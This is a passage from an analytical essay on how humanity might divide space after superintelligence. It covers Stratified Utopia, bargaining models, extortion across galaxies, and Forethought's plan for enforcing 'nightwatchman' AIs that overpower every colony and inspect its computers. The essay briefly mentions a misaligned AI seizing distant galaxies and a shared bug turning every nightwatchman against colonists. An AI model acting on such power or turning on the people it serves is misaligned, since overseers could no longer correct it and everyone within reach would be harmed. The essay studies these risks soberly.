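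The commenter then proposed ignoring any wish that another person should suffer. Cederborg answered with a case in which nobody wishes anyone harm. Two men, Intef and Ahmose, follow different versions of the ancient Egyptian religion. Long ago, builders used the stones of an older temple to build a newer one, which later fell down. Intef believes that anyone who can rebuild the older temple from those stones must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Each would rather lose the stones in an accident than see a capable AI use them wrongly or leave them lying there. If each man can veto anything the AI does, it can do nothing.

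These examples are strong objections to letting every person veto every change. They are much weaker objections to Critch's starting point, because people can fall back on a disagreement point they never approved. Victor may think it outrageous that the talks begin with everyone protected by their own boundary, but his outrage does not lead to anyone being whipped. Cederborg's veto does not cover the temple stones, because they lie inside nobody's boundary and neither Intef's wish nor Ahmose's is about the other man. The two would have to bargain over the stones, or someone would have to decide who owns them.

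## Dividing space by distance from Earth

Intef and Ahmose want the same stones, so one of them can gain only if the other loses. People who want different things can make much better bargains. Most people care about their families, their towns and perhaps their planet. A few want as much as possible of something, such as happiness, and almost all the matter they could use to produce it is far from Earth. In an example Forethought gave in 2025, people with common-sense values take the Milky Way, and total utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach.

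The utilitarians might manage this even if they were few. Forethought describes a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He has a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money. Distant galaxies might be just as easy to buy if hardly anyone else wants them.

A more detailed version of the idea is *Stratified Utopia*, an essay that appeared on the discussion site LessWrong in October 2025. Its author sorts values into two groups:

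| | Mundane values | Exotic values |
|---|---|---|
| **Amount** | Enough for life on a human scale | Always more, without limit |
| **Time** | Mainly the near future | All times equally |
| **Material** | Physical people and places | Simulated ones count just as much |
| **Reach** | Things people can physically affect | Also cooperation with civilisations nobody will ever meet |

Most people hold values of both kinds. The author wants to go to parties and raise children, but also wants total wellbeing to be as high as possible. The author thinks dividing space could satisfy each set of values to about 99 per cent.

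Space would be divided into shells around Earth. The innermost shell would be like the present world, but without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. People in the next shells would live for centuries, those farther out would redesign their bodies, and those farther still would live in simulations. The outermost shells might hold vast numbers of simple minds in constant bliss, or matter arranged in a way that only a much wiser mind could recognise as good.

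The author also considered dividing time, with mundane values first and exotic values taking over everywhere after a million years. But under that plan, somebody would eventually arrive to turn the people on Earth into something else. Dividing space by distance better suits the many people who need only a modest amount of space but want their way of life to last.

Dividing space by distance does not settle how people on Earth should live together. Shore's farmers want to keep their narrow stalls, but the innermost shell has no factory farming, so someone must ban the stalls before the division begins. A reader asked whether people who want to live forever or have mechanical bodies would have to leave Earth. The author thought a bargain might well require it, unless their neighbours didn't mind. Another suggestion in the discussion was that everyone could stay on Earth as a traditional human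 while millions of their copies lived differently in space. That might suit people who regard the copies as themselves, but not a woman who wants to tend her own garden for a thousand years.

### How likely the division is

The author puts the chance of this future at about 5 per cent, based on four premises:

| Premise | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Each part of space goes to whoever values it most | 75% |
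| Value composition | Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when people divide space | 50% |
| Resource compatibility | People with mundane and exotic values still want different parts of space | 45% |
| Persistence | The division lasts | 30% |

Multiplying the estimates gives just over 0.05. This calculation is correct only if each estimate already assumes that the earlier premises are true. The author calls it naive and later gave a range of 5 to 10 per cent. One critic complained that the author had started from an attractive future and then looked for arguments that led to it, and the author agreed that this was fair.

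The author expects many processes to lead to efficient allocation, including trade, bargaining, CEV and even the decisions of a dictator who holds both kinds of values. The author also includes war, because each side would fight hardest for the space it values most. The critic expected a war to leave one winner with everything, which seems more likely unless territory is much easier to defend than to conquer.

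Value composition could fail if one group takes control of everything, or if a misaligned AI's goal is to turn the distant galaxies into paperclips. Aliens might also reach many of those galaxies first. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, humanity meets aliens after 200 million to 2 billion years and ends up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. People content with the Milky Way would still have plenty, so aliens would mainly reduce the share that goes to exotic values.

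Resource compatibility depends on what people want once they are very rich. Forethought expects them to spend most of their wealth on whatever they never get enough of. That could be charity, but also thousands of blissful copies of themselves, shrines to their own image, or galaxies to own like collector's items. People with such wishes would compete for distant space even if they didn't care about making the universe better.

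*Stratified Utopia* has a good reply about status. People who compete for status mostly want expensive things, and distant galaxies would be cheap. People today don't show off by owning as much mass as possible. But this reply does not address someone who simply wants more copies of himself.

The timing of the bargain matters too. Forethought points out that people who bargain now might get most of what they want from modest amounts of a few goods, whereas people who are already very rich might value any further resources in proportion to the amount. An early bargain is therefore easier to reach, but it commits people to values they have hardly had time to think about. It would also have to last for billions of years, during which their descendants' values could keep changing.

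The author suggests that in the best future nobody should have to mourn the loss of something. Such a future may be worth aiming for even if it is unlikely. Counting stars is a poor measure of fairness if one side has no use for them, so giving the other side 99 per cent may be fair. The division might also appeal to a person who is unsure which of her values are right. If she treats her values as parties to a bargain, she may well arrive at the same split. If she instead follows only the theory she finds most likely, she would give Earth as well as the stars to an exotic theory in which she had 51 per cent confidence.

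### Why both sides would swap

The essay includes a small bargaining example. Let x be the share of near space that goes to the exotic side, and y the share of distant space that does. The mundane side's utility is U_m and the exotic side's is U_e:

U_m = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

U_e = x + 100y

All of near space is worth 100 to the mundane side and 1 to the exotic side, while all of distant space is worth 1 to the mundane side and 100 to the exotic side. If the bargaining fails, each side gets half of each region, for a total value of 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If they trade, the mundane side gets all of near space and the exotic side gets all of distant space, so each has 100.

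The swap is the Nash bargaining solution because each side gains 49.5 and no other division gives a larger product of gains. For example, if the mundane side kept 1 per cent of distant space, it would gain another 0.01, but the exotic side would lose 1. The swap is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Kosoy preferred for private universes.

The same formulas support Forethought's claim about small minorities. Suppose the exotic side starts with a tenth of each region. Without a deal, it has 10.1 and the mundane side has 90.9. The Nash solution is still the full swap, which raises both to 100. So the two sides may not need comparable influence, as long as they value the regions this differently.

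### When one side minds how the other uses its galaxies

The mundane side in this example has no objection to anything the exotic side does. To add one, subtract k·y from its utility, where k measures how much it would dislike the exotic side using all of distant space. This term is an addition to the essay's example, as are the results that follow from it:

U_m = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y) − ky

For the values of k in the table below, the mundane side still gets all of near space, so x = 0. The product of the two sides' gains over the equal split is then

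(50.5 + k/2 − (1 + k)y) × (100y − 50.5).

It is largest when y = (5,100.5 + 100.5k) / (200(1 + k)), or when y = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

| k | Exotic side's share of distant space | Mundane side: equal split → deal | Exotic side: equal split → deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.5 → 100 | 50.5 → 100 |
| 49 | 100% | 26 → 51 | 50.5 → 100 |
| 99 | about 75% | 1 → 25.75 | 50.5 → 75.25 |
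| 999 | about 53% | −449 → −426.5 | 50.5 → 52.75 |

The exotic side keeps all of distant space until k is slightly above 49. At that point, its galaxies cancel about half of what near space is worth to the mundane side. The mundane side still accepts the swap because the equal split is worse for it, leaving it only half of near space while the exotic side still uses half of distant space.

At k = 99, the mundane side would have 1 under either the full swap or the equal split, so it would gain nothing by agreeing to the swap. The Nash solution therefore gives the exotic side about three quarters of distant space. At k = 999, the objection is ten times as strong, but the exotic side's share falls only to about 53 per cent. It has 50.5 without a deal, so if it gives up its half of near space, it needs at least 50.5 per cent of distant space to be no worse off. The mundane side ends up with −426.5,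 compared with 101 if it controlled everything.

At k = 9,999 the two sides would have nothing to gain by trading, because the mundane side would care a hundred times as much about distant space as about near space, just as the exotic side does.

These results depend heavily on the disagreement point, and who needs whose permission can matter more than how strongly anyone objects. Suppose each side still has half of near space if talks fail, but nobody may use distant space without an agreement. The exotic side's share then falls from about 75 per cent to about 26 per cent at k = 99, and from about 53 per cent to about 3 per cent at k = 999.

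A rule that requires permission would help the woman in Hill. It would help someone who can't bear the thought of people dancing in another galaxy just as much, since k measures only the strength of an objection. It would also give people a reason to exaggerate how strongly they object.

### Keeping the inner shells ignorant

*Stratified Utopia* also includes firewalls, which block information travelling from the outer shells to the inner ones. People who want an ordinary life may not want to live in a science-fiction story, and their own concerns might seem trivial beside what is happening elsewhere. Firewalls would also stop the inhabitants of outer shells from changing the values of people in the inner ones with arguments or offers, or just by being known to exist.

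This protects people from unwanted exposure, much like UniGov's ban on foreign media. But it does nothing for pigs in an outer galaxy, so it does not reduce k for the woman in Hill. It would also keep her from checking whether the exotic side was keeping its promises.

Firewalls also undermine the exit right. The author recognises that keeping people ignorant of the outer shells seems unjust, since people on the inner shells have worse lives by most standards of welfare. As a remedy, someone who dies on an inner shell would wake up on one farther out if they would approve of this on reflection. A person who believes death should be final would stay dead. Alternatively, people could be copied during their lives, with one copy staying and another moving outwards.

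Somebody who is miserable at thirty might then have to wait until death to leave. Unlike Ruth, the girl in Christiantopia who knew where to find the embassy, she also could not make the decision herself. The authority would have to predict what she would want if she knew about the other shells.

### Futures that are terrible for somebody else

The critic who doubted that a war would end in a fair division also described two people who could not settle their differences by splitting the universe. One thinks the natural world is full of horrible suffering, and the other thinks life in an environment managed entirely by AI is a kind of torture for everyone in it. Each would regard the other's utopia as worse than nothing, no matter where it was.

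The author replied that resource compatibility concerns the values people actually hold, not every possible pair of values. People who want to end suffering in nature, such as the writer Brian Tomasik, usually care about quantities and the long run, so distant space should matter far more to them than Earth. They might leave Earth's forests alone in return for a larger concession elsewhere.

That reply is good but incomplete. People whose main aim is to reduce suffering have little use for galaxies of their own, except to keep them from worse owners. They most need the bargain to limit what others may do in their galaxies, and dividing space by distance does not set such a limit.

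The author admitted having no good answer for a person who cares only about whether any suffering exists on Earth. No number of galaxies could compensate that person for a single suffering animal there. The author thinks such values are rare. The critic answered that some people want to end suffering in nature and others think nature has value in itself, so any future will badly disappoint someone. Neither offered evidence about how many people hold such views, or how much they would accept in exchange.

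Contested holy sites are a more common problem, as the author acknowledges. Some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Elsewhere, the author counts holy places in favour of resource compatibility, because a person who reveres Jerusalem or Mecca cannot accept a copy in another galaxy and so has no reason to want the galaxy. But for the same reason, a distant substitute won't satisfy that person when someone else wants the same site.

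The bargaining example leaves out this difficulty because it treats everyone with mundane values as one side. Even after that side gets all of near space, its members still have to divide Jerusalem. They could keep whatever arrangement is in place on a chosen date, as the Peace of Westphalia did with churches, but that would favour whoever holds the city on that date.

### Easygoers, rivals and bodhisattvas

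People may also disagree about how to use distant space. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) models this as part of a larger question about how many people should hold power after an explosion in AI capabilities. It sorts the people with power into three types:

- Easygoers want a limited amount, such as a good human society in the Milky Way, and care little about the rest of the universe.
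- Bodhisattvas, named after Buddhist figures who seek enlightenment for the sake of all beings, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings. The model assumes that their values are correct.
- Rivals also want as much space as possible, but for purposes that conflict with the bodhisattvas' plans. They might want societies full of copies of themselves, or space that humans never touch.

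An auction then allocates space. The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, while distant galaxies stay cheap. If bodhisattvas and rivals are equally rich on average, B bodhisattvas and R rivals will split distant space in proportion to their numbers, with the bodhisattvas getting a share of B/(R + B). Three bodhisattvas and one rival would split it three to one, however many easygoers there were.

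If very few people hold power, there may be no bodhisattva among them. Suppose bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one person in 10,000. With 100 powerholders drawn at random, the bodhisattvas' expected share is about 1 per cent. With 10,000 it is about 43 per cent, and with many more it levels off at half. Forethought is very unsure of these rates and puts the rate for bodhisattvas anywhere from one person in four to one in a million.

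The result depends at least as much on the number of rivals for distant space. In its 2025 essay, Forethought guessed that if one person in N is an altruist, altruists make up about 10 in N of the people whose wants grow in proportion to resources. If N is 10,000 and all the altruists are bodhisattvas, they would get only 0.1 per cent of distant space, not half. The Milky Way example seems much less promising with that many rivals for the remaining galaxies.

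The rival who wants space left untouched has a crossing preference. He can buy galaxies and leave them empty, much as a conservationist might buy part of the Amazon to save it from loggers. But he would be just as pleased if another owner left them empty, and he regrets every galaxy that the bodhisattvas settle. If each untouched galaxy matters equally to him, he does as well in the auction as a bodhisattva does. If he cares only about keeping all of space untouched, buying half the universe gains him nothing if anyone settles even one galaxy in the other half.

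The formula also assumes that a rival's galaxy is worth nothing to the bodhisattvas. That is reasonable if the galaxy is empty, but rivals could fill their galaxies with suffering. Suppose each of these galaxies is c times as bad as a bodhisattva's galaxy is good. The total value would then be (B − cR)/(R + B), a variant that Forethought does not consider. If there are as many rivals as bodhisattvas, the total is zero at c = 1 and negative for any larger c, in which case the bodhisattvas would prefer that nobody had settled distant space, even though they own half of it.

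If most people with power are rivals, Forethought hopes they can cooperate on moral public goods, which everybody values a little. Suppose each of N people can spend one unit of resources on a private project worth 1 to them, or on a shared good worth m to every person. If everyone chooses the shared good, each person gets N × m, which is more than 1 when N is greater than 1/m. More than a million people could therefore benefit from funding something that each values only a millionth as much as their own project.

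Preventing cruelty could be such a good, since closing a pig stall satisfies everybody who objects to it. But each person would rather let the others fund it, so the plan needs a government or an enormous voluntary agreement. More participants also bring risks, such as destroyers, who would ruin the universe if a single actor could do so. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that a single actor could. In the bodhisattva model with destroyers, adding powerholders helps only up to about 10,000. Forethought guesses overall that the best number is higher than its simple models suggest.

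### Threatening what someone else cares about

A preference that crosses borders can also expose its holder to extortion. In Forethought's example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals because Bob cares about them. Suppose Alice and Bob each own a galaxy, and Alice can build either a holiday resort, worth 10 to her, or pig farms, worth 9. To Bob, the farms are worth −50 and the resort 0. If Bob did not care about pigs, Alice would build the resort without any payment from him.

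Because Bob does care, Alice can threaten to build the farms. If that threat sets the disagreement point, bargaining starts from 9 for Alice and −50 for Bob. The resort gives them 10 and 0, a total improvement of 51. If they can transfer resources at equal value, Nash bargaining splits the improvement equally, so Bob pays Alice 24.5 not to build the farms, even though she already preferred the resort.

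A border cannot prevent this, since the farms would stay in Alice's domain. Bob could protect himself by hiding his concern, but then nobody would take it into account when setting the rules. A firewall might block Alice's demand, but it would also block an honest offer from Bob to pay someone who really wanted to farm pigs not to do so.

Extortion is worthwhile only if the victim has something the extorter wants. In the bargaining example from *Stratified Utopia*, the exotic side has little reason to threaten people on Earth, because all of near space is worth only 1 to it. Bodhisattvas are much more vulnerable to extortion, since they care about minds everywhere and own galaxies that the rivals want.

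Some people may refuse to give in to threats, and some threateners may then carry them out. Forethought warns that this could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small part of all resources. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones, and some may also take fewer resources to produce. The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's cruel 1 per cent. Forethought therefore thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices, though it has not studied the problem closely. Researchers publish little about it, partly because spreading the ideas could make threats more likely.

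A ban on threats would have to distinguish Alice from an owner who sincerely wants the farms. If the farms were worth 11 to Alice, she would build them whether or not Bob cared, and his payment to stop her would be a moral trade that left both better off. In both cases, Alice announces that she will build farms, Bob pays, and she builds the resort. To tell the cases apart, the border authority would have to know what she would have done if Bob had been indifferent.

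It would also have to know what she did afterwards. If Alice lives in the Andromeda galaxy, news from her takes more than two million years to reach Bob. Even then, computers running one kind of mind may look from space much like computers running another, as Forethought points out in a discussion of trade between galaxies. If the pigs were simulated, Bob could keep paying for millions of years without learning that Alice had built the farms anyway.

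## An enforcing AI in every star system

Bob would have less trouble with Alice if an AI he trusted were already in her galaxy. Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would arrange this by requiring everyone who leaves the solar system to take along a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of rules wherever they settle. Both call this AI a nightwatchman, after the minimal state that Nozick defended.

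The earlier proposal is a passing remark in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, America and China agree to slow down AI development, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes what happens next in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Superintelligent AIs solve the philosophical problems that have solutions, then help human governments plan the settlement of space. The team left this part out of the main text because it worried that officials in Washington would find the galaxy auctions too weird.

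### Who gets the galaxies

Each person receives a claim to part of the universe within humanity's reach and may sell it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated the average claim at a ten-billionth of the total, which could still be a whole galaxy. The supplement considers making people wait before they sell. It also considers handing out space in instalments, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a thousand years, which would give people time to notice problems.

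The obvious objection is that people who happen to be rich when superintelligence arrives could buy up everyone else's claims, and today's inequality would then last as long as the stars. Something similar happened on a small scale in Russia in the 1990s, when ordinary people received vouchers for shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few buyers took control of the companies. Inequality in galaxies may also affect more than luxury. If matter and energy limit how long a mind can run, the owner of a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one.

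A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also block the trades of near space for distant space that made the division attractive. Assigning space in instalments seems better, because most of it would stay unassigned while people find out what selling leads to. The reader who estimated the average claim doubted that many claims would be sold, because there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of the owners.

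*On owning galaxies*, an essay critical of the whole idea, doubts that property rights would survive superintelligence. That seems right about property rights that nothing enforces, because owning a galaxy means little if the first ship to arrive can keep it. The AI Futures Project's remark about nightwatchmen, AIs that would enforce these rights, offers an answer. Every probe sent to colonise another star could carry a nightwatchman, which would stop the colony from sending out its own probes to seize what belongs to others.

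### Rules against slavery and torture

The scenario also forbids slavery and torture everywhere, even in a galaxy that someone owns. The team admits that even advanced AI might have to think for some time about exactly where the limits lie. For example, it would have to work out what makes an experience bad, and whether a bad experience is acceptable when a very good life depends on it.

These definitions could matter more to the woman in Hill than who owns what. If life in a narrow stall counts as torture, she gets her wish in every galaxy without giving anyone anything in return, but otherwise the rules don't help her.

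One reader asked why AIs that could settle such questions shouldn't also settle the rest of moral philosophy before anyone negotiates over space. A member of the team replied that the AIs might well be able to, and that leaving it to them was basically the right move, but the team had wanted to describe a concrete result. He agreed that making AIs good at philosophy could be very hard.

Other readers thought two prohibitions were far too few. Wei Dai, who had the exchange with Kosoy about private utopias, asked what would stop religious believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful forever. He expected the practice to spread as people competed to prove their loyalty. A defender of the scenario guessed that few people would lock themselves in so completely, and thought that agreeing to tolerate each other's religions had worked better than most other deals people had tried. The defender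 also wondered about adding a rule that nobody may commit themselves permanently without some awareness of what they are giving up.

A critic responded by citing the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, which he thought was obviously terrible for Afghan women. "Live and let live" is a fine rule between Catholics and Lutherans who each want their own church, but in Afghanistan it left some people in charge of others without their consent.

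A right to leave would help such people. The scenario doesn't specify one, though its defender suggested adding it. The right would also be harder to use in space. A girl who wanted to leave a colony in another galaxy would need a ship, and the nearest community willing to take her might be thousands of years away.

### Why nobody can punish Andromeda

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, published on 26 August 2026, develops the passing remark into a plan. It starts from the difficulty of punishing anyone very far away.

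If one community in the Andromeda galaxy conquered another, the news would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth at the speed of light, and any fleet sent in response would need at least as long to arrive. The conquerors would have at least five million years to enjoy what they took and prepare for the fleet. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, observes that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, as when ships carried messages between England and Australia. The delay from Andromeda is about ten million times as long.

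Somebody would also have to volunteer to punish the aggressor. A war across millions of light years would take a lot of resources, and each nearby galaxy would rather strengthen its own defences and leave the fighting to another. Aggressors who foresee this have little reason to fear punishment. Forethought concludes that whatever enforces the rules must already be present where a crime would happen, and must act before it does.

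### Three harms from a single star

Space may be defence-dominant, which means that holding a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering one. Suppose an attacker needs the output of ten stars to overcome the defences that one star can power. A quiet religious colony with a single star then has little to fear from its neighbours, and communities could mostly live in peace without a common government. But the same advantage would protect a colony of torturers, and a fleet sent to end the torture would probably lose.

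Forethought thinks that even with borders this strong, one star system could do enormous harm by racing for resources, destroying everyone else, or creating suffering on a vast scale.

If groups may keep whatever they reach first, they will race. Suppose two groups want the same galaxy, which is worth 100 to each of them. If both travel at an ordinary speed, each has an even chance of getting there first, so its expected gain is 50. If only one burns extra fuel worth 30, it is sure to win and gains 70. Both therefore burn the fuel, which leaves their chances even but cuts each group's expected gain to 20. Across the universe, such races could waste a great deal of energy and favour what Forethought calls "locust" values, which aim only at acquiring and consuming more. Forethought is unsure how bad the waste would be, since nobody knows whether people could harvest a star's energy fast enough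 to make their probes much quicker.

A reckless or murderous colony might also be able to kill everybody. Forethought's example is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and if someone could tip a small region of it into a more stable one, the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle in its path. No warning could arrive before it did, and nobody would survive to punish whoever caused it.

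The last danger is that a colony runs vast numbers of miserable minds, which would be many orders of magnitude worse than all the factory farms on Earth. Nothing crosses the border in this case, and the people who object are in the same position as the woman in Hill.

### How rare failures add up

Forethought thinks that with so many star systems, and with their cultures slowly drifting apart, somebody somewhere is bound to do these things. If each of N systems has a probability p of going wrong, and they go wrong independently of one another, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does is therefore

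1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose p is one in a billion. Forethought describes billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least 10¹⁵ systems.

| Star systems | Expected number that go wrong | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 million | practically 100% |

Forethought notes that this reasoning does not quite work for vacuum decay, because physics may rule it out everywhere. Damon Binder, another researcher Forethought cites, thinks there is about a 25 per cent chance that anyone could trigger it deliberately, even with the most advanced technology possible. On his estimate, the risk rises towards 25 per cent as people settle more systems, but no higher.

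How far the damage from a single failure can spread also matters. One vacuum bubble could destroy everything it reached, and one colony of locusts could send out thousands more, but cruelty may be confined to one system. If p is one in a billion, a million of the 10¹⁵ systems would be cruel. Someone who weighs all the happiness in the universe against all the misery would give them little weight unless each was about a billion times as bad as an ordinary system is good.

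The woman in Hill would notice, because she wants the practice to exist nowhere. So would anyone who thinks happiness in one place cannot make up for torture in another. For people who simply add everything up, the case for policing cruelty in every system depends on p being much larger than one in a billion. It could easily be that large, considering how many human societies have kept slaves.

### What the nightwatchman would do

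If a few thousand people from Shore set out for another star, Forethought's plan would put a nightwatchman on their ship. A nightwatchman sent later might find that the colonists had moved on faster than it could chase them, or had built enough weapons to defeat it. Slow probes that can't copy themselves could perhaps travel without one, but nobody yet knows exactly which missions could be exempt. Forethought would prefer to delay departures until people have thought hard about the rules and until technology is close to its limits, so that the designers know what the nightwatchman has to guard against.

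When the colonists arrive, the nightwatchman makes sure it can always overpower anyone else in the system. It tracks their industry and any new superintelligent AI they build, which must either share its aims or be unable to interfere with it. It lets no probe leave for another star without a copy of itself on board, and it enforces whatever limits people have agreed on to prevent races. It also enforces a universal code on everyone in the colony: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical suffering. In all other matters the colonists govern themselves.

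Forethought says the enforcing AIs would need to be 100 per cent reliable, meaning that the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future should be far below one. If a million of the 10¹⁵ systems each attempt something catastrophic, the AIs must miss no more than one attempt in a hundred million to keep the expected number of disasters down to a hundredth. Forethought thinks backups, error correction and mathematically verified software may make this possible, though nobody can do it today.

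The code does not mention a right to leave, which is surprising because the nightwatchman controls every departure and could protect such a right more easily than UniGov's embassies could. It could find out what the colony's children wanted, overrule parents who kept them from leaving, and insist on a place for them aboard the next ship. But this would mean interfering in families, and Forethought wants the nightwatchman to intervene only in disasters.

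### Looking inside

In the AI Futures Project's version, the AI's only job is to stop probes that leave to take other people's space. It still has to watch the factories inside the colony, because a colony that wants to get rid of the AI will build the weapons there. A machine for triggering vacuum decay would also do its damage from inside the colony's own domain.

A rule against cruelty requires a much closer look, because a colony can break it without launching a ship or building a weapon. The nightwatchman has to find out what the colony's computers are running, and the number it must check depends on the wording of the rule. Forethought forbids suffering only on an astronomical scale, which presumably takes a great deal of computing power, so inspecting the largest sites might be enough. The AI Futures Project forbids any torture or slavery, and a single tormented mind might fit on a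 computer in someone's cellar. To enforce that rule reliably, a nightwatchman would have to check every computer capable of running a mind.

So people have to choose between tolerating small cruelties and accepting inspection everywhere. Forethought would tolerate the small cruelties. This would disappoint the woman in Hill, since a few barns full of pigs fall far short of an astronomical scale. Forethought compares its inspections to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "freedom tags", wearable devices through which an authority could monitor everybody, but it hopes that monitoring large-scale industry will be enough and that individuals won't have to wear tags.

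Inspection might reveal less than people might fear. An airport sniffer dog lets an officer check a suitcase for explosives without reading the letters inside. Researchers use the term "structured transparency" for systems like this, which reveal one fact and keep everything else private. This approach seems promising for detecting weapons but is harder to imagine for detecting suffering, because finding out whether a mind is miserable probably requires learning a lot about what it thinks and feels. Even if the nightwatchman kept what it learned to itself, the colonists would still know that it had read their minds.

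Some buyers may want a galaxy that nobody inspects. They should expect to pay more for it, since other people would fear what might be hidden there. Suppose an inspected galaxy sells for 100 units, and Kim would pay 130 for the same galaxy without a nightwatchman. If ten billion other people would each give up a hundred-millionth of a unit to have it inspected, together they would give up 100 units. A seller who had to compensate them would ask Kim for 200, so she would settle for the inspected galaxy.

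Someone would have to collect the money on behalf of the ten billion, because a hundred-millionth of a unit is too little for any of them to negotiate over. More seriously, the people with the worst plans may be willing to pay the most for privacy. The price also compensates only outsiders. Any minds that Kim torments get nothing, and after vacuum decay nobody could spend the money. A surcharge is a sensible way to deal with harmless secrets that make others nervous, but not with the dangers that the nightwatchman is there to prevent.

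### Contracts across light years

A nightwatchman could also make agreements between distant communities binding, if both sides wanted that. In Forethought's example, Earl lives on Earth and wants someone to run copies of him. Andy lives in Andromeda and wants hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. They agree that Earl will make hedonium and Andy will run the copies. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep making hedonium for two million years before he finds out, and Andy's other trading partners may take even longer to hear of it. The threat to stop cooperating with a cheat, which keeps many neighbours honest, is almost useless at this distance. If a nightwatchman in each galaxy checked and enforced the deal, both could safely sign it.

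This would be very useful for moral trade. Hill could pay Shore's colonists to keep their pigs outdoors and rely on the nightwatchman to enforce the agreement. The code would not have to mention pigs, and the inspectors would enter only the barns of people who had agreed to inspection.

The same service could make extortion worse. Alice could sign a contract with an accomplice that obliged her to build the pig farms unless Bob paid. The nightwatchman would enforce the contract, so she couldn't back down, and Bob would have every reason to believe her threat. The nightwatchman must therefore refuse to enforce some contracts that everyone signed freely, and somebody has to write the rule for deciding which.

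A contract may also outlast the people who made it. Shore's colonists might promise to keep their pigs outdoors for a million years in return for a payment that their grandchildren finish spending. Courts on Earth sometimes release people from a bargain when circumstances change. It would be cruel to the descendants if the nightwatchman never did this, but Earl couldn't rely on the contract if it did so often.

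### Taxes and votes

Forethought is less sure about taxes. A nightwatchman might collect them to pay for research, defence against aliens, or moral aims that many people share. Taxes would prevent free-riding, and collecting them need not involve much surveillance, since a little evasion would not be catastrophic. But someone has to decide how to spend the money, and the bodhisattvas and their rivals would disagree about what a fund for impartial moral purposes should buy.

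The nightwatchmen would also accept new rules from legitimate authorities. For example, everyone might vote to forbid something, or a physicist might discover another way to destroy the universe, which every nightwatchman would then have to watch for. Forethought doubts that many such discoveries would come after people leave, since they will probably have learned most of the relevant physics by then.

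Voting would be very slow. If Earth counted the votes, ballots from Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to arrive, and the result would take another 2.5 million to get back, while Earth was already living under the new law. The voters would be long dead by then unless people had learned to live for millions of years. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages from the centre, so they will keep whatever code they have at that point.

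Who may vote is also an open question, since a community that can copy its members could outvote all the others. Forethought leaves such questions to further work and points to the AI Futures Project's supplement, which discusses markets and democratic votes as ways to decide what is harmful enough to forbid.

### Keeping the rules for a very long time

Forethought's biggest worry about its plan is that people could lock in a bad code. A long code that is hard to change might end moral progress everywhere. If the American founders had been able to send out nightwatchmen to enforce the Constitution of 1787, those nightwatchmen might still be returning people who escaped from slavery. Even the harmless-looking rule about property depends on what the people writing the code think a person can own. But a short code leaves gaps for clever people to exploit, and a code that is easy to change gives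 them a chance to rewrite it.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values without error, and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors see things differently. An AI can stay the same for a million years because computers can check copies of a program against each other and repair any that have changed. Suppose an enforcing AI keeps three copies of a rule, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of picking up an error before the next check. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail before that check. The chance of this is about three in a trillion, and more copies would make it smaller.

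This protects the rule against accidents, but it preserves the designers' mistakes just as well. It also doesn't settle how the rule applies to things the designers never imagined, such as a kind of mind that enjoys what would be agony for a human. The nightwatchman has to use judgment in such cases, and it might judge wrongly for a very long time.

Yudkowsky objected to starting from a division because nobody could later repair its rules. Forethought's plan allows updates, which partly addresses this objection, but whoever controls the updates then controls the law in every settled galaxy. Forethought also argues that the alternatives would lock in far more. People could fill the universe with hedonium, which would end diversity, or let a very wise AI make every important decision, which would end most of their freedom. Three prohibitions would lock in much less, and may be close to the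 minimum needed to avoid a catastrophe.

Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people have settled everything within reach and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other, because a disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others. Most lives might come after that point, particularly if civilisations first lie dormant for billions of years, in which case only a small fraction of all people would have to live under surveillance.

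This works well for races and vacuum decay but, as Forethought concedes, does nothing about suffering. A sadist could wait for his nightwatchman to switch off. If most lives do come later, most victims would too, and people who want no torture anywhere would have to insist that the nightwatchmen stay.

### The same fault everywhere

If every nightwatchman has the same design, they could all fail in the same way. Since each can overpower everybody in its system, a bug that turned them against the colonists would be a catastrophe everywhere at once. Engineers could reduce this risk by using several very different designs that enforce the same rules. But every additional design is another chance for a serious flaw, and one flawed design could let somebody destroy everything within reach.

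Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and flaws in different designs are independent. If every system uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that it fails everywhere. With ten designs, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but the chance that all ten are flawed falls to one in 10²⁰. The real chance of a shared failure would be much higher, since the same people would probably write the code for all ten and might make the same mistake each time.

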